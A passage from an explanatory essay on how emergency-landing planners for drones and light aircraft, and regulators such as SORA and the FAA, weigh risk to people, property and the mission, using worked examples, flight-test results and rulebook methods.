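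Suppose that the cargo aircraft hits 50 square metres wherever it lands and kills half the people it hits in the open. It can aim for a car park of 10,000 square metres with 20 people walking about, a field of 20,000 square metres with one person in it, or the roof of an office building of 2,000 square metres with 100 people inside. The roof cuts the chance of death to 1% of what it would be outdoors. (All these numbers are invented.)

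| Site | People per square metre | People in the area hit | Chance that each dies | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car park | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Field | 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.00125 |
| Rooftop | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |

The rooftop has a quarter of the car park's expected deaths, although people are 25 times more densely packed under it. This result depends on a guess that the roof cuts the chance of death to 1%. If the roof cut it only to 5%, the rooftop would have 0.0625 expected deaths, the most of the three sites.

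The table's figures also depend on the aircraft reaching the site it aims for. Suppose the car park is directly below, but the aircraft has a 2% chance of falling short of the rooftop and a 10% chance of falling short of the field. If it falls short of either, it hits a street with 0.01 people per square metre, where the formula gives 0.25 expected deaths. Aiming for the field then gives an expected 0.9 × 0.00125 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.026, deaths. Aiming for the rooftop gives about 0.017, so under strict priority the aircraft aims for the rooftop.

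A weighted sum could still favor the field. If a life is valued at $10 million, and landing on the roof does $100,000 of damage while landing in the field does none, the expected cost is $270,500 for the rooftop and $261,250 for the field. The rooftop figure counts the damage only in the 98% of cases where the aircraft reaches the roof.

### A weighted sum over Milan

In *Evaluating Risk to People and Property for Aircraft Emergency Landing Planning*, Di Donato and Atkins (2017) designed a planner for light aircraft and small drones and tested it on data from Milan. The planner searches OpenStreetMap, a free online map, for landing sites in open spaces such as parks, farmland and lakes. It removes any area within 10 metres of a building, power line, road, railway or tree, then discards spaces too small to hold a circle with a 30-metre radius.

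To estimate where people are, the planner combines Italy's 2011 census with phone records from November and December 2013. The phone records give the volume of calls and texts in each square of a grid, 235 metres on a side, every ten minutes. The planner blends the two:

share of people in a square = (1 − r) × census share + r × phone share

Here r is the phone activity across the whole grid divided by its usual peak for that kind of day, capped at 1. At night r is small, so the estimate relies mostly on the census, which makes sense because a census counts people where they sleep. During business hours it relies mostly on the phone data.

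Each landing site gets four scores, for risk to people on the ground, risk to property, risk to the aircraft and the size of the site. The first three can be 0 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), depending on the type of land and the time of day. The size score runs from 0 for the largest sites to 1 for the smallest. The planner takes a weighted sum of the scores, with a weight of 0.25 for each, so risk to people on the ground counts no more than risk to the aircraft.

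For example, grass outside business hours scores 1 for risk to people and 0 for risk to property and the aircraft, because people use parks in their free time. Water scores 0 for people and property and 1 for the aircraft. A busy lawn and a lake of the same size therefore tie, and if the lawn is in a larger size class, the planner selects it, putting people at risk to protect the drone. Under a strict priority ordering, the planner would always select the lake.

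Different weights could fix this. With weights of 100 for people, 10 for property and 1 each for the aircraft and the size of the site, one step in the people score would be worth 50, while all the other scores could total at most 12. The planner would then rank sites in strict order of priority, with people first. Di Donato and Atkins present their risk levels as an illustration and say that acceptable levels would need careful discussion with the people affected.

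The safety of people aboard has no separate score. That suits a drone, but in a light aircraft the aircraft's score would have to serve as the measure of the pilot's safety. It would be a poor measure because a water landing can wreck an aircraft while everyone aboard survives, as happened on US Airways Flight 1549.

The planner also counts the people under the route. Changing the weights can't produce a strict order here because the number of people varies almost continuously. The planner searches the grid for the route with the lowest total score, which is the risk score of the landing site plus an amount for each square the drone crosses. With the settings used for Milan, crossing a square of average population adds 0.0075. A landing site where the drone faces low instead of medium risk of damage lowers the total by 0.125, so the planner will fly over about 17 more squares, or 4 kilometres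 of averagely populated land, to reduce that risk.

Di Donato and Atkins show two routes from the same point in the city centre on Friday 8 November 2013. At 6 a.m. the centre was nearly empty, so the drone crossed it and landed on a cleared building site with a landing risk of zero. By 9 a.m. people had arrived for work, so the drone flew south out of the centre and landed in a farm field, with more risk to itself but fewer people beneath its route. Both choices look sensible, but two routes are weak evidence that the planner would hurt fewer people than a pilot would. The population figures are shares of a fixed total rather than head counts, so the planner can use them to compare how many people different squares hold, but not to calculate expected casualties.

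*Certifiable Autonomous Flight Management for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Atkins, 2011) describes an earlier approach that is closer to strict priority. An uncrewed aircraft in trouble may first divert from populated land and busy airspace, and only then decide whether to continue a reduced mission, land or crash deliberately. This order is easy to follow when there is empty land nearby, but over the middle of Milan every route out passes over people, so the aircraft still needs a way to compare routes.

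### Whether to use roads

The Milan planner treats roads as hazards. But *An Off-Runway Emergency Landing Aid for a Small Aircraft* (Di Donato and Atkins, 2015), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proposed a tool that picks out straight, clear stretches of road for the pilot of a light aircraft whose engine has failed.

*Emergency highway landings in general aviation* (Holzman and de Voogt, 2017) examines accidents in which pilots landed on highways. In 29 cases the aircraft collided with motor vehicles, causing 23 minor and two serious injuries to people on the ground. Another 19 aircraft hit power lines, and seven of those collisions were fatal, presumably for people in the aircraft. Power lines therefore look like the greater danger to a pilot. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to protect, so its planner should give more weight to avoiding traffic, and a list of good landing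 roads compiled for pilots could lead it to choose the wrong road.

### Safe2Ditch and the camera check

A map can't show whether someone is standing in a field today. Safe2Ditch, which NASA's Langley Research Center developed for drones under 55 pounds, uses a camera to check. *Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) lists the system's priorities in order as people on the ground, property on the ground, and then the drone.

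In the full design, software monitors the drone's health and takes over when the drone can no longer complete its mission. It estimates how long the drone can keep flying and rules out the landing sites on a stored list that are out of range. It scores the rest on distance, size and the probability that the site is empty, using weights that the operator can adjust. If no site is in range, the drone starts descending where it is.

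The scoring does not enforce the stated order. A large site close by can outscore a smaller one that is more likely to be empty. Property does not appear in the score, so whoever compiles the list of sites has to protect it by leaving out places where a landing could hit something valuable.

As the drone approaches the site, its camera checks for movement. In the 2018 version, the drone diverted to another site if it detected even one moving object inside the first. The software could not detect someone sitting still, and Glaab and colleagues suggest that the drone could sound a warning to make people move.

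The system was tested in 13 flights with a six-rotor drone and two landing sites, one clearly better than the other. In seven flights, a radio-controlled truck drove around the better site carrying a foam board about as large as a person seen from above. In the other six, the site was empty and the drone never diverted needlessly. Six flights are too few to establish that false alarms are rare, since a system that diverted needlessly a third of the time would still have about a 1 in 11 chance of not doing so in six flights.

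The average times with the truck present, counted from when it came into the camera's view, were:

| Cruising height | Time to detect the truck | Time to divert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 metres | 1.3 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 120 metres | 1.5 seconds | 40 seconds |

The camera detected the truck quickly, but the software was slow to determine that the truck was inside the landing site. Small errors in measuring the drone's position and tilt cause errors in the calculated position of an object on the ground, and these grow with distance. The delay matters because a damaged drone needs its remaining height and battery to reach another site. The test drone descended at 1.5 metres a second, so it could lose 60 metres in 40 seconds. It made one diversion at a height of only 31 metres.

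In 2019, Petty, Glaab and Glaab tested a drone that had only one available landing site, and drove a truck around one quarter of it (*Safe2Ditch Steer-to-Clear Development and Flight Testing*). A hard constraint against landing on an occupied site would have left the drone with nowhere to land. Safe2Ditch instead divides the site into quarters, tracks moving objects until the drone has descended to 20 metres, then lands it in the quarter farthest from them.

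The drone chose the correct quarter in 13 of 19 flights. It had done so every time in simulation, where the software knew the truck's exact position. In the failed flights the camera still saw the truck, but the software placed it in the wrong part of the site. With so few flights, the true success rate could be from about 43% to 87%. Even 87% would be low for a system meant to keep a falling drone away from people, although picking a quarter at random would be right only 25% of the time.

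None of the test drones was failing. In 2018 a safety pilot triggered the emergency with a switch, and in 2019 a low-battery setting could also trigger it. One benefit listed in NASA's *Safe2Ditch Technology* is a set of controls that let a disabled drone reach its landing site, but that component was only a placeholder in the 2018 prototype. Ancel (2024) described NASA flight tests in which software on small drones assessed risk during flight and carried out contingency plans, either automatically or on a pilot's command. As in other run-time assurance systems, this software was independent of the main autopilot.

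### Garmin Autoland

A crewed aircraft that can reach a runway rarely has to choose between off-airport landing sites such as lawns and lakes. Garmin Autoland is a system for light aircraft that takes over in an emergency and lands on a runway without a pilot's help. King Air Magazine reports that Garmin introduced the system in 2019, that the FAA first certified it in 2020, and that more than 1,700 aircraft in service have it.

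AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* (2025) explains that someone aboard can activate Autoland manually, and that it activates itself if the pilot stops responding, for example through lack of oxygen. It then selects an airport, informs air traffic control and flies the approach and landing. The runway must be within range, long enough for the aircraft and clear of dangerous weather. It may be far from the pilot's destination, so Autoland puts the safety of the people aboard above the mission. Because Autoland chooses only among runways, which airports keep clear, a landing that protects the people aboard usually protects people on the ground too.

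Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The aircraft was carrying two pilots and no passengers (ABC News, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025). It had suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen (McMillin, *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*, 2025). Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing in a statement quoted in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025).

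The first accounts wrongly said that the pilot had been unable to fly. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* reported this, then added an update that the crew had made a conscious decision. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and chosen to leave Autoland engaged.

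The landing is good evidence that Autoland can bring an aircraft down safely after a real fault. We can learn little from it about how the system ranks safety against the mission, because the King Air landed at the airport it was already flying to.

### Other aircraft, deliberate crashes and aid flights

Di Donato and Atkins left midair collisions out of their Milan planner because they assumed controllers would clear a path for an aircraft in distress. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, include other traffic. They plan landings near Washington, D.C., for a Cessna 182 whose engine has failed, using flight paths recorded on 29 January 2025, the day an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there. They add helicopter routes and no-fly zones from aviation charts because the recordings miss some low-flying and military aircraft.

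The planner also uses a sum, adding a penalty for time spent in or near busy airspace to a penalty for people under the route. Its search method comes from Tekaslan and Atkins's *Gradient Guided Search for Autonomous Contingency Landing Planning* (2025), which dealt with risk on the ground. In the new tests, its routes had a lower combined risk than the best simple routes made of arcs and straight lines. With only airspace risk included, planning took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop, during which a gliding Cessna would lose roughly 40 feet.

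Time in busy airspace is hard to place in the ranking because it covers two kinds of harm. The Cessna might hit an airliner, which threatens lives, or controllers might have to hold the airliner back, which mostly costs money. Flying over more homes to reduce the risk of a collision would trade one risk to life for another, but doing so to prevent delays would put the airlines' schedules above the safety of people on the ground. A single penalty for time in busy airspace doesn't separate these cases.

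The German Aerospace Center's work on cargo drones also puts reducing airspace and ground risk ahead of saving the aircraft. In *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) write that contingency management aims to minimise risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft while trying to preserve the drone. They describe a plan for deliveries to a North Sea wind farm in which a drone in trouble returns home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashes into the sea to protect workers and turbines.

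The same last resort would be wrong for a drone carrying relief supplies after a flood. Nobody may know of a safe place to crash it, and later deliveries may depend on it, so losing the drone could lead to deaths even if nobody is underneath. Nagarajan and colleagues consider three uses, which also include cargo flights between small airports. Protecting people on the ground comes first in all three, but the uses differ in how much the mission matters compared with saving the drone, so a fixed order for those two levels would suit only some operators.

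### Crowds that the data miss

An error in the population estimate can be far larger than the differences between landing sites. In the earlier example, the field held one person and had 0.00125 expected deaths. If 2,000 people came to watch a football match there, expected deaths would rise to 2.5, but a planner using the old estimate would still choose the field.

Phone data should help a drone avoid crowds, but they can miss a full stadium. Di Donato and Atkins found that when Inter played AC Milan at the San Siro stadium on 22 December 2013, phone activity around the stadium was high before the match, at half-time and after the final whistle, but much lower during play, when the stadium was full. Their planner raises a site's risk to people by one level when activity exceeds twice its usual value for that time of day. It detected the crowd around San Siro on the evening of another match,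 but a drone that checked only during play might find nothing unusual. Operators could load the fixture list before take-off, as Di Donato and Atkins suggest for planned events, or keep the higher risk level for a few hours after each spike.

Phone activity also falls at night, even though people remain in the city. The planner relies on the census at those hours, which works for homes but would miss a night shift at a factory. During the day, a square 235 metres wide can contain both a packed playground and an empty lawn, and the phone data can't distinguish them. The data are also up to ten minutes old, long enough for a drone at 50 mph to cross 57 squares.

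Another approach infers crowds from context. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) gives satellite images and information about nearby places to an AI model that handles both pictures and text. In one test question, it is 9 a.m. on a Thursday with a football match nearby, and the model has to judge which sites, including a metro depot, a scenic area and farmland, are suitable for landing. The study reports that the method identified risks much more accurately than the alternatives tested, though on questions created for the study itself. The model runs on remote computers, which causes delays. It also depends on the quality of satellite images from other suppliers and needs a source of information about events such as the match.

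A planner can account for unexpected crowds by including their probability. If the field has a 1 in 100 chance of holding 2,000 people and otherwise holds one, the average is about 21 people, and the expected deaths from landing there rise from 0.00125 to 0.026. Adding the risk of falling short brings the total for aiming at the field to about 0.049, nearly as high as for the car park. The drone may therefore avoid a field that has no crowd 99 days out of 100. A camera check lets it use the field on those days and divert on the other, if it detects the crowd while it is still high enough to reach another site.

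## How drone regulators limit risk to people and property

Regulators act before take-off, while a landing planner matters only once a drone is in trouble. They mainly limit how likely a flight is to kill a bystander. Below that limit, the operator may fly almost any mission and doesn't have to reduce the risk further. The limit is a risk threshold for a whole series of flights instead of one choice in the air.

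In Europe, operators of medium-risk flights can meet the rules by using SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method and released the current version, 2.5, in May 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted that version in September 2025. Finland's transport regulator, Traficom (2026), has accepted only version 2.5 for new applications since 31 March 2026. UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* sets out a British adaptation of SORA.

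### One death per million flight hours

JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) aims for fewer than one third-party death on the ground per million flight hours. JARUS chose the figure so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do.

Regulators set separate limits for collisions with crewed aircraft. The limit is one collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly look out for each other, and one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart. If every collision killed everyone aboard, the looser limit would allow 0.2 deaths per million flight hours from hitting two-seat aircraft, and the stricter one about 0.16 from hitting airliners with 155 people aboard. The limits differ by a factor of 100 but would allow roughly the same death rate.

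SORA's target of one in a million covers every cause, including bad weather and human error, while the one in a billion that engineers often quote for airliners limits a single kind of equipment failure. Comparing the two directly makes SORA look laxer than it is. NASA's *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022), a set of workshop slides, explains where the airliner figure came from. When the FAA wrote its rule, about one flight hour in a million ended in a fatal accident, and system failures caused a tenth of those accidents. Dividing that tenth among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures gives one in a billion for each.

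A target per flight hour lets total deaths grow with the number of drones. A fleet that flies 200,000 hours a year could kill one person every five years while meeting the target, and ten such fleets could kill two people a year. The NASA workshop discussed whether larger fleets should meet a stricter target, since a resident under a busy delivery route bears more risk than one under a quiet route, even if every flight meets the same standard. However, according to the slides, the public accepts other kinds of transport that are less safe than aviation, and zero risk would mean no flights at all.

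### From the target to an allowed failure rate

SORA starts by giving the operation a ground risk class. The class depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density in the area where it could come down, including a buffer around the planned flight. For three sizes of drone, the classes include:

| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m across and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
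| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uninvolved people | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA |

Each extra point means roughly ten times the risk. The operator can subtract points for mitigations, such as flying when fewer people are around or fitting a parachute. If the final class is still above 7, SORA no longer applies, and the operator may need to have the drone certified much like a crewed aircraft.

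Suppose a delivery drone is 2.5 metres across, can reach 30 metres a second and flies over a suburb with just under 5,000 people per square kilometre. It starts in class 6. It drops one class because it is too light to break through a roof and another because it has a well-tested parachute, which leaves it in class 4.

The operator also needs an air risk class, which runs from class a, where crewed aircraft are hardly ever present, to class d, where encounters are most likely. If the suburb is in class b, SORA puts the operation at level III on a scale from I to VI, which JARUS calls the SAIL (Specific Assurance and Integrity Level). The level represents how confident everyone should be that the flight will stay under control. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document from the register of the Estonian transport regulator, Transpordiamet, gives the assumed rate of losing control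 per flight hour as 10 to the power of minus the level, which at level III means less than once in 1,000 flight hours.

The formula for expected casualties leads to the same figure. Assume that the drone's critical area, which EASA defines as the ground where anyone standing would be expected to die, is 20 square metres. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, that area holds 0.1 people on average, so each loss of control would cause 0.1 expected deaths. Roofs and the parachute each cut this tenfold, to 0.001. The rest is one division:

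allowed losses of control per hour = target deaths per hour ÷ deaths per loss of control = 0.000001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.001

A comment that EASA published in a consultation gives the same ratio, with about 1,000 losses of control for each death at level III.

Without the parachute, the drone would be in ground class 5 and at level IV, which allows it to lose control no more than once in 10,000 hours. The operator can choose a parachute or a drone that loses control a tenth as often, whichever is cheaper. The operator would have less choice in busy airspace, because air class d requires level VI regardless of what is on the ground.

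SORA also limits the danger to people outside the planned area, in case the drone flies away. In this example, the operator must consider everything within 5.4 kilometres, the distance the drone covers in three minutes at top speed. If the drone has only the most basic safeguards against flying away, that area must average fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre, and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 may gather within a kilometre. The operator should have a procedure for finding out about such crowds in advance. This procedure would identify a football match at the San Siro, which the Milan planner could miss during play.

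### What the operator has to prove

An operator at level III must meet 17 safety objectives, with standards of evidence that rise with the level. It doesn't have to measure how often its drone loses control. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 hours of flying without a loss of control. For the reliability of the design, level III generally requires only a declaration, backed by evidence if the authority requests it. For the flight procedures, an independent body has to verify the operator's claims. The safety target determines how much the operator must do, but approval is weak evidence that a particular drone meets that target.

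SORA gives little guidance on what a drone should do after losing control. JARUS expects emergency procedures either to restore control or to minimise hazards until the flight ends, but it doesn't rank the hazards, so operators could use a ranking like EVAA's. Software that steered a failing drone away from people might qualify the operator for a lower ground risk class, because authorities may accept mitigations that JARUS doesn't list. But lowering the class by one point requires cutting the risk by about 90%. That would be hard to show for Safe2Ditch, which sometimes chose the wrong part of the landing site in tests.

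The purpose of a flight doesn't affect the result of a SORA assessment. A drone carrying blood has to meet the same target as one carrying takeaway food, so an urgent mission is not allowed to pose more risk to bystanders.

### Property and infrastructure in SORA

SORA covers only the risk of killing third parties on the ground or in the air. A drone flying over a fenced yard of new cars with no people in it would be in the lowest ground risk class, however many cars it could damage. Damage to the operator's own aircraft doesn't count either. JARUS has left the risk of two drones colliding to a future edition.

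JARUS defends this partly on the grounds that deaths are well defined and hard to conceal, so regulators can count them reliably. Damage to critical infrastructure, such as a power station, is harder to measure, and countries differ in how seriously they take it. JARUS recommends a separate risk assessment with the organisation responsible for the infrastructure. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) keeps this approach and also excludes liability, insurance, privacy and environmental protection from SORA.

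The separate assessment matters because SORA's ground risk class counts only people the drone might hit. It would leave out deaths from a blackout, as in the earlier power line example.

### The US rules for small drones

The FAA's Part 107 rules, which cover drones of up to 55 pounds, date from 2016 (Knobbe Martens, *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*). Unlike SORA, they protect property directly. Section 107.19 requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. Section 107.23 bans careless or reckless flying that endangers someone else's life or property, and dropping objects in a way that creates an undue hazard to people or property.

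Like the rules for crewed flight, both sections list people and property without ranking them, and "undue" has no numerical threshold. A pilot flying over the yard full of new cars would have to consider how a crash might damage the cars.

The 2021 rules on flying over people protect only people. A drone that weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) qualifies if it has no exposed blades that could cut skin. Heavier drones can qualify if their impact would injure a person less severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, about that of a one-pound weight dropped from 11 feet. The limit rises to 25 foot-pounds for drones that accept tighter restrictions on where they fly. A drone can also qualify by obtaining an airworthiness certificate. SORA also puts drones of 250 grams or less in its lowest class if they are slow.

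The injury limits cap how badly a drone can hurt someone, whereas SORA caps how often deaths occur. An unreliable drone can meet an injury limit if it is light and soft enough. An 80-pound delivery drone could not, no matter how rarely it failed, because it would gain 25 foot-pounds of energy in a fall of less than four inches.

### Part 108 and flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 generally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which makes most deliveries impossible without special permission. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace case-by-case waivers with a standard route to approval, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes how responsibility would shift from the individual pilot to the company. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists staff training, detailed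 records and protection against cyberattacks among the company's duties.

The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and missed its original deadline for a final rule, which was 1 February 2026 according to DroneXL (2026) and 2 April according to DLA Piper. It sent a final version to the White House for review on 10 July, without making the contents public (Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before a new deadline (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

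DroneXL calls right of way the most contested part of the proposal, because it would change which aircraft has to yield when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet at low altitude. The FAA reopened public comments on the subject in January 2026. Requiring the drone to yield fits a ranking of people above mission, since only the other aircraft has anyone aboard. Giving the drone right of way would make deliveries easier, but could shift more of the responsibility for avoiding a collision to a pilot who may not see the drone. Designers could still put people first by programming the drone to dive out of the way whenever a collision was close, even if it had right of way.

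### Leaving property to insurers and courts

The main argument for limiting only risk to people is that money can replace most property. If operators have to pay for what they break, a regulator doesn't need to decide how many damaged roofs are acceptable per million flight hours. Each operator can work out whether a better map or a different route would cost less than the damage it prevents.

This arrangement replaces the lower half of EVAA's ranking, property above mission, with a weighted sum. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator earns $2 from each delivery and wrecks a $20,000 car once in 100,000 deliveries. The damage costs it an average of 20 cents a delivery, so it keeps flying. If property strictly outranked mission, even that small risk would stop the deliveries. Few people would want to ban a delivery service because it occasionally destroys a car, so the weighted sum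 seems better for ordinary property.

The arrangement is fair to the car's owner only if the owner can identify the operator and recover the full loss. If the operator has neither insurance nor enough money, the owner may have to pay. Irreplaceable objects also need separate protection, as infrastructure does. The US duty to avoid undue hazards to property also lets regulators act even before any damage occurs.

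### Two drones and a crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix, nine minutes apart. The crane had been standing for about two hours, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Its operator felt an impact at 9:49 a.m., stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone hit. The NTSB (2025) factual report on the 9:49 collision records a battery fire, and both it and the NTSB report on the 9:58 collision record substantial damage to the drone but no injuries. DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions* reports that each drone weighed more than 80 pounds and that wreckage was scattered across a nearby car park.

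The FAA and the NTSB both opened investigations after two Amazon delivery drones crashed in Arizona. Amazon paused its deliveries there the next day and announced that they would resume the day after, following an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). Property damage was enough to bring in two federal agencies and briefly interrupt the mission, though the agencies may have been more concerned about the people the wreckage could have hit.

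The NTSB declined to investigate a later Amazon drone incident in Texas that caused only minor damage, according to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Nobody was hurt in the Arizona crash, which the agency did investigate, so the extent of the damage seems to have influenced its decision, even though SORA would count neither crash as a harm.

The collision at 9:58 also shows a weakness in limits expressed per flight hour. Drones that share maps and software can make the same mistake one after another, and a per-hour rate doesn't capture this. If drones lost control independently, once in 1,000 hours each, two crashes into one crane within nine minutes would be extremely unlikely. JARUS recommends checking for shared failures when an operator flies several drones in relation to each other, as in a light show, and delivery fleets need the same check.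 An operator could also hold every drone bound for the area as soon as one stops responding, which would delay some parcels but give staff time to find the crane.

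## Rulebooks: ranked rules with risk thresholds

Regulators can approve drone flights because they accept a small risk of killing a bystander. Strict priority for human safety would allow no such risk, so it would ground every aircraft. In an emergency, it would make the aircraft choose where to land based on even the smallest difference in risk.

Self-driving cars face the same problem, since any trip could kill a pedestrian. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed a method for writing down ranked rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) calls such a set of rules a rulebook. The method isn't specific to cars. In 2026 Wongpiromsarn, who had helped devise it, added risk thresholds so that tiny risks don't determine every decision.

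### Comparing two outcomes

A rule in a rulebook is a formula that scores every possible outcome. The score is zero if the outcome fully complies with the rule, and it rises with the seriousness of the violation. A crude rule for a speed limit would give 1 to any trip that broke the limit. Censi and colleagues prefer to count how long the car was speeding, or to multiply that time by how far it went over the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so briefly. For collisions, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which makes the car brake hard even if it can't avoid hitting someone.

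Measuring the degree of harm would correct Ethan's choice between the crowd and the walker. A rule that counted the people in danger would score the crowded field 100 and the walker's field 1, so the tractor would not affect the choice.

The designer ranks the rules by importance, but may give two rules equal rank or leave them unranked against each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, on every rule where it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

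Suppose a designer ranks harm to people above both damage to property and harm to animals, but does not rank those two against each other. An aircraft can hit an empty barn, land in a pasture and kill a cow, or land on a playing field and injure a child. The barn and the pasture are both better than the playing field because neither violates the top rule, which is to avoid harming people. They cannot be ranked against each other, because the barn is worse for property and the pasture is worse for animals. The software may choose either unless the designer ranks property against animals.

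Censi and colleagues deliberately do not treat any outcome as impossible or forbidden, so the aircraft can still choose a least bad option when every option is terrible.

### Strict priority and weighted sums as special cases

If the designer puts all the rules in a single line, the comparison becomes strict priority.

A designer can merge two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which multiplies each rule's score by a positive number and adds the results. If the rules stay separate, one outcome is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on both or a higher rule favours it. Merging every rule this way turns the whole rulebook into a weighted sum. A designer can also combine weighting with ranking. For an air taxi, one rule at the top could add deaths aboard to deaths on the ground, and another at the bottom could add repair costs to the cost of delays.

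Censi and colleagues allow three changes to an existing rulebook. A designer can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these changes reverses an existing preference between two outcomes. If EVAA worked this way, a city could add a rule about noise near schools, but that rule could never outweigh the one against colliding with a light aircraft. Allowing only these changes would also have prevented Ethan's detailed lists from reversing the general ranking of the aircraft above property.

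Oxford (2026), in *Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts*, describes a similar arrangement in which the law sets the base rules and manufacturers add lower-ranked rules of their own.

A rulebook can still rank rules badly. In one test, nuTonomy's engineers made two fake vehicles appear to the planner about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres a second, and limited the car's braking so that it could not avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, which gave the car more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above avoiding other collisions, it chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. An aircraft manufacturer worried about lawsuits could likewise rank rules so that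 its aircraft would accept a more harmful crash to avoid blame.

### Turning uncertain outcomes into a risk

The 2019 rulebooks compare outcomes, but an aircraft has to choose before it knows what will happen. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a risk measure, which turns the range of possible outcomes into one number, and a threshold. Only the amount above the threshold counts:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

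The software then compares these excesses the way the original rulebooks compare violations. Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that people behave similarly, turning to less important goals once they have met the critical ones or found them impossible to meet.

The most familiar risk measure is expected value, which multiplies the harm in each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Expected casualties are an example. Another measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages the harm over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

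Suppose an aircraft can fly over a quiet street, with a 400 in a million chance of killing one person, or over a grandstand, with a 4 in a million chance of killing 100. Both paths have the same expected value of 400 deaths per million flights. But in the worst 10 of every million flights, the street path kills one person each time, while the grandstand path kills 100 people in four flights and nobody in the other six, an average of 40. These averages over the worst flights are the paths' CVaRs, so with a CVaR threshold of two deaths, only the grandstand path would have excess risk.

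A simpler measure, value at risk, can get this badly wrong. It gives the level of harm that the aircraft would exceed in no more than a chosen share of flights. Suppose that share is 10 in a million. A disaster at the grandstand is rarer than that, so the value at risk is zero for the grandstand path and one death for the street path, and the grandstand path would look safer.

CVaR suits people who think that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each, but it can favour a path that kills more people on average. If the chance of a death on the street rose to 1,000 in a million, the street's CVaR would still be one, and the aircraft would still choose the street over the grandstand, even though that would kill two and a half times as many people on average.

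Wongpiromsarn's method also accounts for how people react to the machine. In one example, a car approaches pedestrians on a pavement at 15 metres a second. Gentle braking would make any impact slower, but some pedestrians might think the car was giving way and step into the road. Braking therefore raises the chance of a collision from 0.1% to 1%, and the expected harm, measured as the square of the impact speed, from 0.225 to 1.75. Gentle braking would still look safer than keeping the same speed if we considered only the worst possible outcome. An aircraft's manoeuvres can also affect how others behave, as in Ethan's intruder scenario, where the other aircraft matched the uncrewed aircraft's turn.

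The car could also stop abruptly or move one metre out of its lane, and either would prevent a collision. If the rulebook allows a 0.1% chance of hitting someone, the car keeps its speed and its lane, because doing so breaks no other rule. Under a stricter limit, it moves over if the lane rule allows a one-metre deviation and stops if it doesn't.

### Three landing places and a moving threshold

Suppose that the cargo aircraft has lost an engine and can ditch in a marsh, land at a nearby airstrip or continue to its destination. Its three rules, from most to least important, cover expected deaths, expected damage and lateness. The figures are invented:

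| Option | Expected deaths per million such emergencies | Expected damage | Hours late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marsh | 10 | $200,000 | 48 |
| Airstrip | 100 | $5,000 | 24 |
| Destination | 400 | $8,000 | 0 |

The threshold for damage is $10,000 and the threshold for lateness is zero. Changing only the threshold for deaths gives:

| Threshold for deaths (per million) | Excess: marsh | Excess: airstrip | Excess: destination | Choice |
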